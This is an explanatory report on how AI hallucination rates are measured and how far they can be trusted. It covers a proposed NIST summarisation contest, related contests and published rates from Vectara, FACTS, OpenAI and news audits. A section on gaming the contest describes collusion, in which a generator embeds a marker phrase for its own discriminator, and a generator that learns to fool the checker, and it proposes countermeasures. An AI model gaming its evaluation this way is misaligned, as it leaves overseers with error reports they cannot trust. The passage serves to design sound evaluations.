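Suppose prompters request 100 accurate texts and 100 misleading ones. Eight of the texts meant to be accurate have a false main message, and 25 of those meant to mislead have a true one. Using the requested type as the truth label would mislabel 33 of the 200 texts, or 16.5%. A discriminator that judged every text correctly would then be scored wrong on about one text in six. Annotators therefore have to check each text.

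### ELOQUENT and SHROOM

Other contests have tried parts of this design. ELOQUENT, a lab at the European evaluation conference CLEF, has run a human-or-machine task and a hallucination task. In the first, Voight-Kampff, teams generated texts to test whether detectors from PAN, another CLEF lab, could distinguish them from human writing. In the second, HalluciGen, language models produced and detected hallucinations in paraphrases and translations. A combined NIST stage would go further by testing the same texts for both machine authorship and hallucination, and its annotators would have to compare claims with 25 articles instead of a short passage.

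The SHROOM contests focus on detecting hallucinations. The 2024 edition covered English text generation, and later ones covered multilingual question answering and scientific text. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth, which was about images. Participants received an image, a prompt and a response. They estimated the probability that each character of the response belonged to a hallucination, and sorted the hallucinations into five types, such as inventions and miscounts. This closely resembles the proposed task for discriminators, with an image in place of the articles.

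The 2026 contest attracted 27 teams and 623 submissions in Chinese, English, French and Italian. The best systems reached an average correlation of 0.58 with the annotators' marks and an average overlap score of 0.51. The overlap score is the number of characters that both a system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. Finding the exact words that are wrong is still difficult, although many entries used fairly small open models.

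The leading positions were also uncertain. When Vázquez and colleagues resampled the test set, the 95% interval for the top English team's rank ran from 1st to 10th on a score that also counts the type of error. NIST's contest would probably have far fewer test items than SHROOM-Visions, which had roughly 1,200 per language, so NIST should publish intervals for ranks and not declare a winner when they overlap widely.

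Unmarked responses caused another problem. If neither the annotators nor a system marked anything, the system got full points for that response. Annotators left 15.5% to 25.5% of the test responses unmarked, depending on the language, so a program that never marked anything would get an overlap score of about 0.16 to 0.26. Actual systems left 30.7% to 46.0% unmarked. The organizers suggest a separate measure for how well systems recognize responses without errors.

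The contest also compared three ways of collecting errors: choosing ordinary model outputs at random, selecting outputs with an AI judge, and having people insert errors into texts. Rankings on the judge-selected outputs and the inserted errors were very similar, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97. Correlations between rankings on the random outputs and the inserted errors ranged from 0.58 to 0.91. This is another reason to base the main ranking on ordinary summaries.

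Several teams entered detectors that used only the text, not the image. NIST should run a similar discriminator without access to the articles. If it did nearly as well as the other discriminators, they might be responding to suspicious wording instead of checking the evidence.

### How competitors could game a factual stage

The scoring rules already discourage some tricks. Copying and very short summaries lose coverage, padding earns nothing, and vague claims get no credit. NIST should also split the summaries into claims itself, because a team that supplied its own list could combine several errors into one claim.

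Memorizing the answers is harder to rule out, even with sealed systems and hidden test data. In the 2026 challenge, NIST lets approved systems call commercial models from a published list. A company could update such a model after the deadline, so NIST should fix the version and use articles published after that version's training. NIST also reserves the right not to release the full test set. Withholding it protects topics for later rounds but prevents outsiders from checking the labels. As a reasonable compromise, NIST could release the articles and labels for topics it will not use again.

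A team can also enter many nearly identical systems and advertise whichever scores best by chance. Suppose the systems are equally good and each measured error rate has an independent standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The best of three entries will look about 1.3 points better than it is, and the best of 50 about 3.4 points better. This is a realistic concern, since one company filed more than half of the entries in the pilot's last discriminator round. In NIST's 2026 format, prompters' submissions are numbered from 1 to 3, and NIST will announce limits for participants at the start. Each team should also name its main entry before it sees any results.

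Collusion between the two tracks would be harder to notice. Four of the six outside teams that entered generators in the pilot also entered discriminators, according to lists published by Lee and Iyer. A team could train its generator to put an unusual phrase next to doubtful claims so that its own discriminator would recognize them. NIST could prevent much of this by rewriting all claims in a uniform style and excluding each team's own summaries when scoring its discriminator.

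The random sample of claims that people label would also expose a generator that had learned to fool the checker, because people would find an error rate unusually far above the one the checker reported. NIST should draw the sample after the deadline. Confident writing can mislead annotators too, so they should see the claims in a neutral style before they read the full summary.

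## Reading published error rates

NIST has not run a factual stage yet, so anyone choosing a generator has to rely on error rates that companies, researchers and broadcasters publish. For OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, these rates range from 1.1% to 30.4%. To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know which reference, unit of counting, checker and documents the evaluators used.

### Vectara's old and new leaderboards

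The best-known rates for summaries come from Vectara, which also sells the checker that produces them. Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard* gives the results of the original test as of August 2025. Vectara asked each model to summarize 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN and the Daily Mail, using only the text provided. The rates cover the 831 documents that every model summarized. Vectara's checker, HHEM-2.1, scores each summary as a whole against its source document.

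By then the test could barely separate the leading models. GPT-4o's rate was 1.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points on 831 documents, even if the checker made no mistakes. Summary length also affects the ranking. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B had a lower rate than Claude Opus 4.1, 3.7% against 4.2%, but its summaries averaged 65 words and Claude's averaged 107. Per 10,000 words of output, Qwen had 5.7 flagged summaries and Claude had 3.9.

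In late 2025, Vectara introduced a harder test with about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. The new prompt forbids inference and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length. Most of the well-known models with results on both tests did much worse on the new one.

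| Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% with high reasoning, 4.9% with minimal | over 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3%, or 7.7% for the May 2025 version | over 10% |

Vectara attributes the higher rates to longer and more difficult articles, and its results show more hallucinations in both. But the prompt and the length of the summaries also changed. The limit allows 2,000 words for a 10,000-word article, compared with the 60 to 120 words typical of the original test, and a longer summary has more chances for error. Vectara did not report results for the old documents with the new prompt, so it's impossible to say how much each change contributed. Flash-Lite's rate hardly changed, which suggests the new test is much harder for some models than for others.

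Refusals are also treated differently, because each model's new rate covers only the articles it summarized. Suppose a model would hallucinate in 10% of its summaries if it summarized every article, but it refuses the hardest 5% of articles, where it would have hallucinated half the time. Its published rate would be 7.9%. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and it left models below 95% out of its main chart.

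HHEM-2.1 did little better than chance on FaithBench's difficult cases, so it may also miss many errors on the leaderboard. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates from FaithJudge, the method that provides a judge with annotated summaries of the same article.

| Model | HHEM-2.1, original test | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.9% |
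| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 7.7% | 9.8% |

FaithJudge's material comes partly from FaithBench, so harder passages explain some of the increase. The models' order also changes, which matters more to someone choosing a model. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest rate of the five in the first column and the lowest in the second.

### FACTS Grounding and its judges

Google's FACTS Grounding gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request to summarize it, rewrite it or answer a question about it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the original prompts but uses new judges. A response fails if any informative claim lacks support in the prompt, or if the response is too vague to answer the request. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge every response, and the score is the average of their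 pass rates.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in the paper, 74.2%. In March 2026, Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%. The judges make too many mistakes for us to conclude from these scores that the best models still fail about a quarter of the time. Cheng and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published accuracy, precision and recall imply the following counts.

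| Judge | FACTS Grounding version | Ungrounded responses caught, of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 | 69 |

The new judges catch many more ungrounded responses than the old ones, but on average they also reject 22% of the grounded ones. If the same rates applied on the leaderboard, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%, so GPT-5.2's score would be close to the maximum.

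The judges' error rates may not be the same for every model. At these rates, the judges would pass about 42% of a model's responses even if all of them were ungrounded, but OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Either o3 gave many responses that failed to address the request, or the judges were better at catching its errors. Some apparent false alarms may also be real errors that the human raters missed.

The change of judges probably explains a large drop in Gemini's score. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the first version, 13.6 points above the score in the second version. Both versions used the same prompts. If 10% of the model's responses were ungrounded in both versions, the error rates in the table would still produce an expected score of 87% with the old judges and 74% with the new ones.

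### Tests with documents and tests of memory

Cheng and colleagues also report FACTS Parametric, a test of 2,104 factual questions that models answer without documents or a search tool. All the answers are in Wikipedia, so the models probably encountered them in training. The table gives the share of responses that counted as accurate.

| Model | Grounding, with a document | Parametric, from memory |
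|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest combined FACTS score, which covers recalling facts, following a document, image questions and web search. It scored 13 points higher than its predecessor at recalling facts but 5 points lower at following a document, so someone who wanted a summarizer would have had reason to prefer the older model.

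Claude scored 30.6%, but the other 69.4% can include questions it declined to answer as well as questions it got wrong. Anthropic reported the two separately for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on these results, the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of questions in a multilingual test of obscure Wikipedia facts and was unsure about 55.2%, so 27% of the answers it committed to were wrong. Both 12.1% and 27% are legitimate error rates, but neither measures how faithfully the model would summarize a document.

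The same notes report a score of 70.2% for Mythos Preview on SimpleQA Verified, another test of memory. Scores on this test depend on how unanswered questions are counted. Suppose a model attempts 50 of 100 questions and gets 40 right. Its accuracy is 40% over all questions and 80% over those it attempted. Google combines the two in a harmonic mean, which gives 53%. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports accuracy over all questions, which is 40% in this example. In August 2026, Epoch AI also added an instruction not to abstain and retired the scores it had measured without that instruction. The new scores measure a model's recall of facts, but they are a poor guide to how often it would make up an answer when allowed to decline.

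HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* scored faithfulness and factuality separately for 37 models. Overall, the models did well on faithfulness to their instructions and material but worse on facts about the world. A low error rate on a document-based test is therefore weak evidence that claims a model adds without support from the document will be true.

### What OpenAI's 4.2% measures

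OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model, listed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The figures appear under an alignment heading, and the accompanying text describes a test on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make misleading claims about its own capabilities. The benchmark is probably this test, since 12.2 is 2.9 times 4.2. If so, a typical error would be a claim to have a tool that the model doesn't have, and the 4.2% has little to do with summaries.

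The rates also changed after publication. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page for the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%, while Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4% and also returned. This temporarily increased Astra's advantage from about threefold to almost fivefold. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the details of the run, which is about as large as Astra's rate.

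Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the technical documentation gives hardly any details of this benchmark and omits the number of test items. The margin of error depends on that number. For a rate of 4.2%, it is about 1.8 points with 500 items and about 0.6 points with 5,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate test built from conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures how often a new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the test uses only conversations with a reported error. The comparison may also favor the new model, because these conversations include mistakes that its predecessors are known to make.

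### Do models that reason longer summarize better?

The fairest comparisons use one model with different amounts of reasoning. On Vectara's original test, GPT-5 had a rate of 4.9% with minimal reasoning and 1.4% with high reasoning, a difference well beyond chance. The gain for o4-mini was smaller and less consistent, with rates of 6.8% at the low setting, 4.6% at the default and 5.1% at high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same rate with extended thinking (4.5%) as without it (4.4%).

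In comparisons between different models, reasoning models sometimes do worse than models without extended reasoning and sometimes do better. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3. But the spring 2025 versions of the two models had nearly equal rates, at 7.7% and 8.0%. On FACTS Grounding, o3 and o4-mini scored below GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without extended reasoning, while GPT-5 scored far above it. HKU Business School found that reasoning models were better at avoiding hallucinations.

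On its new test, Vectara reports an error rate of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and more than 10% for several other reasoning models. One guess is that these models draw conclusions from the text, which the new prompt forbids. Checking this would take a test like the one for GPT-5, run on the long articles, that compares the same model at different reasoning settings. For now, the label "reasoning model" is a poor predictor of faithfulness, so it makes sense for users to test the setting they plan to use.

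### Why GPT-5's rates run from 1% to 30%

The two lowest figures for web-checked errors come from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2, as reported by Aigazine. OpenAI used prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the responses.

| Published rate | What counts as an error | Unit | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | A false claim | Claim | Prompts like those in ChatGPT |
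| 7.3% | At least one major false claim | Response | The same prompts |
| 1.4% | Content the document does not support | Summary | Short news articles |
| Over 10% | Content the document does not support | Summary | Articles of up to 32,000 tokens |
| 30.4% | Any unsupported claim, or failure to address the request | Response | Documents of up to 32,000 tokens, with several kinds of task |

Changing the unit raises the rate from 1.1% to 7.3%, even though the second figure counts only major errors. The 30.4% figure is measured against a different reference. A true statement that is missing from the document would pass OpenAI's web check but fail FACTS Grounding. The FACTS tasks also require long answers about long documents, and a response with no errors can still fail if it does not address the request.

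The judges' errors may account for most of what remains. At the error rates measured on the 320 rated responses, a failure rate of 30.4% would mean that about 23% of responses were ungrounded. The judges would catch somewhat more than half of these, which accounts for 13 to 14 percentage points of the failure rate, and the other 17 points would be false alarms. This estimate is rough because it leaves out responses that failed for not addressing the request.

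The 1.4% and 30.4% figures both come from comparing a whole text with a document, so the gap between them is due mostly to differences in document length and in the checkers. HHEM-2.1 probably misses many errors, as the FaithJudge results suggest, and the FACTS judges raise many false alarms. The 1.4% is the most relevant figure for a newsroom summarizing short articles, but the newsroom should expect its own editors to find more errors than that. None of the five figures is a good forecast for NIST's task, which has 25 articles per summary.

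### Audits of news answers

Leaderboards usually test a model through its programming interface, but people mostly use finished products, which may search the web, choose their own sources and run a cheaper version of the model. For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. The BBC journalists who rated the answers found significant problems in 51% of them. Factual errors were introduced in 19% of the answers that cited BBC content, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles had been altered or did not appear in them.

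In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

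The 45% includes missing attributions, lack of context and opinion presented as fact, so it is not a hallucination rate. These problems matter to a news reader, but an answer can have one and still be true. The 20% is closer to a rate of factual error, although it also includes outdated information, which may be faithful to an old article. The assistants have changed considerably since the tests in 2025.

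The 2026 study of AI browsers looks more favorable, with 82.8% of sentences fully supported, but the browsers summarized an article that was already open, so they did not have to find a source. A language model also judged the sentences one at a time, whereas the broadcasters' journalists judged whole answers.

A single error can sometimes matter more than the error rate. In December 2024, an Apple feature that summarized iPhone notifications produced a false BBC headline saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. The case does not show how often the summaries were wrong, but even a very low error rate would not have made that headline acceptable to the BBC.

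### Summaries of science and medicine

Summaries of specialist texts can contain errors that a general checker is likely to miss. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

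They also found that model summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to contain broad generalizations. This figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which overstates the ratio between the two rates when the error is common. For example, if 20% of human summaries overgeneralized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of model summaries did, which is still a large difference but only 2.7 times as many.

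Rates for clinical notes look far lower, mainly because they are measured in a different unit. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 450 notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. The notes came from 18 experimental setups, so the results average over better and worse prompts.

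| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |

The hallucination rate is a percentage of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a percentage of the sentences in the much longer transcripts. Comparing the two rates suggests that omissions were a little over twice as common as hallucinations, but there were nine times as many per note. There were also more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a test that measured only unsupported content would have missed most of the major errors.

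Summaries written by physicians also contain errors. In *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), Williams and colleagues compared summaries by physicians and GPT-4 Turbo for 100 hospital stays. Physician reviewers who did not know who or what had written each summary rated the overall quality as similar. Counting omissions as well as false statements, they found an average of 2.91 errors in the model's summaries and 1.82 in the physicians', a difference of about 60%. The potential for harm was low for both, but higher for the model's. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old.

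### Questions to ask of a published rate

- Does an error mean that the claim is false, or that the supplied documents don't support it? Do true additions count?
- Is the rate per claim, per sentence or per summary, and how long are the summaries?
- What happens to refusals and to answers that are too vague to be wrong?
- How many errors did the checker miss, and how many correct texts did it reject, when people checked texts like these? Does the company that publishes the rate also sell the checker or one of the models?
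- How long and difficult were the documents? Did the evaluators choose them because earlier models had failed on them?
- Which version of the model did they test, with what prompt and reasoning setting? Have any of these, or the judges, changed since the last published figure?
- How many items were in the test, and how large is the margin of error?
- How much important content did the summaries leave out, and how serious were the errors?
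- How often do people make the same errors on the same documents, according to the same checker?
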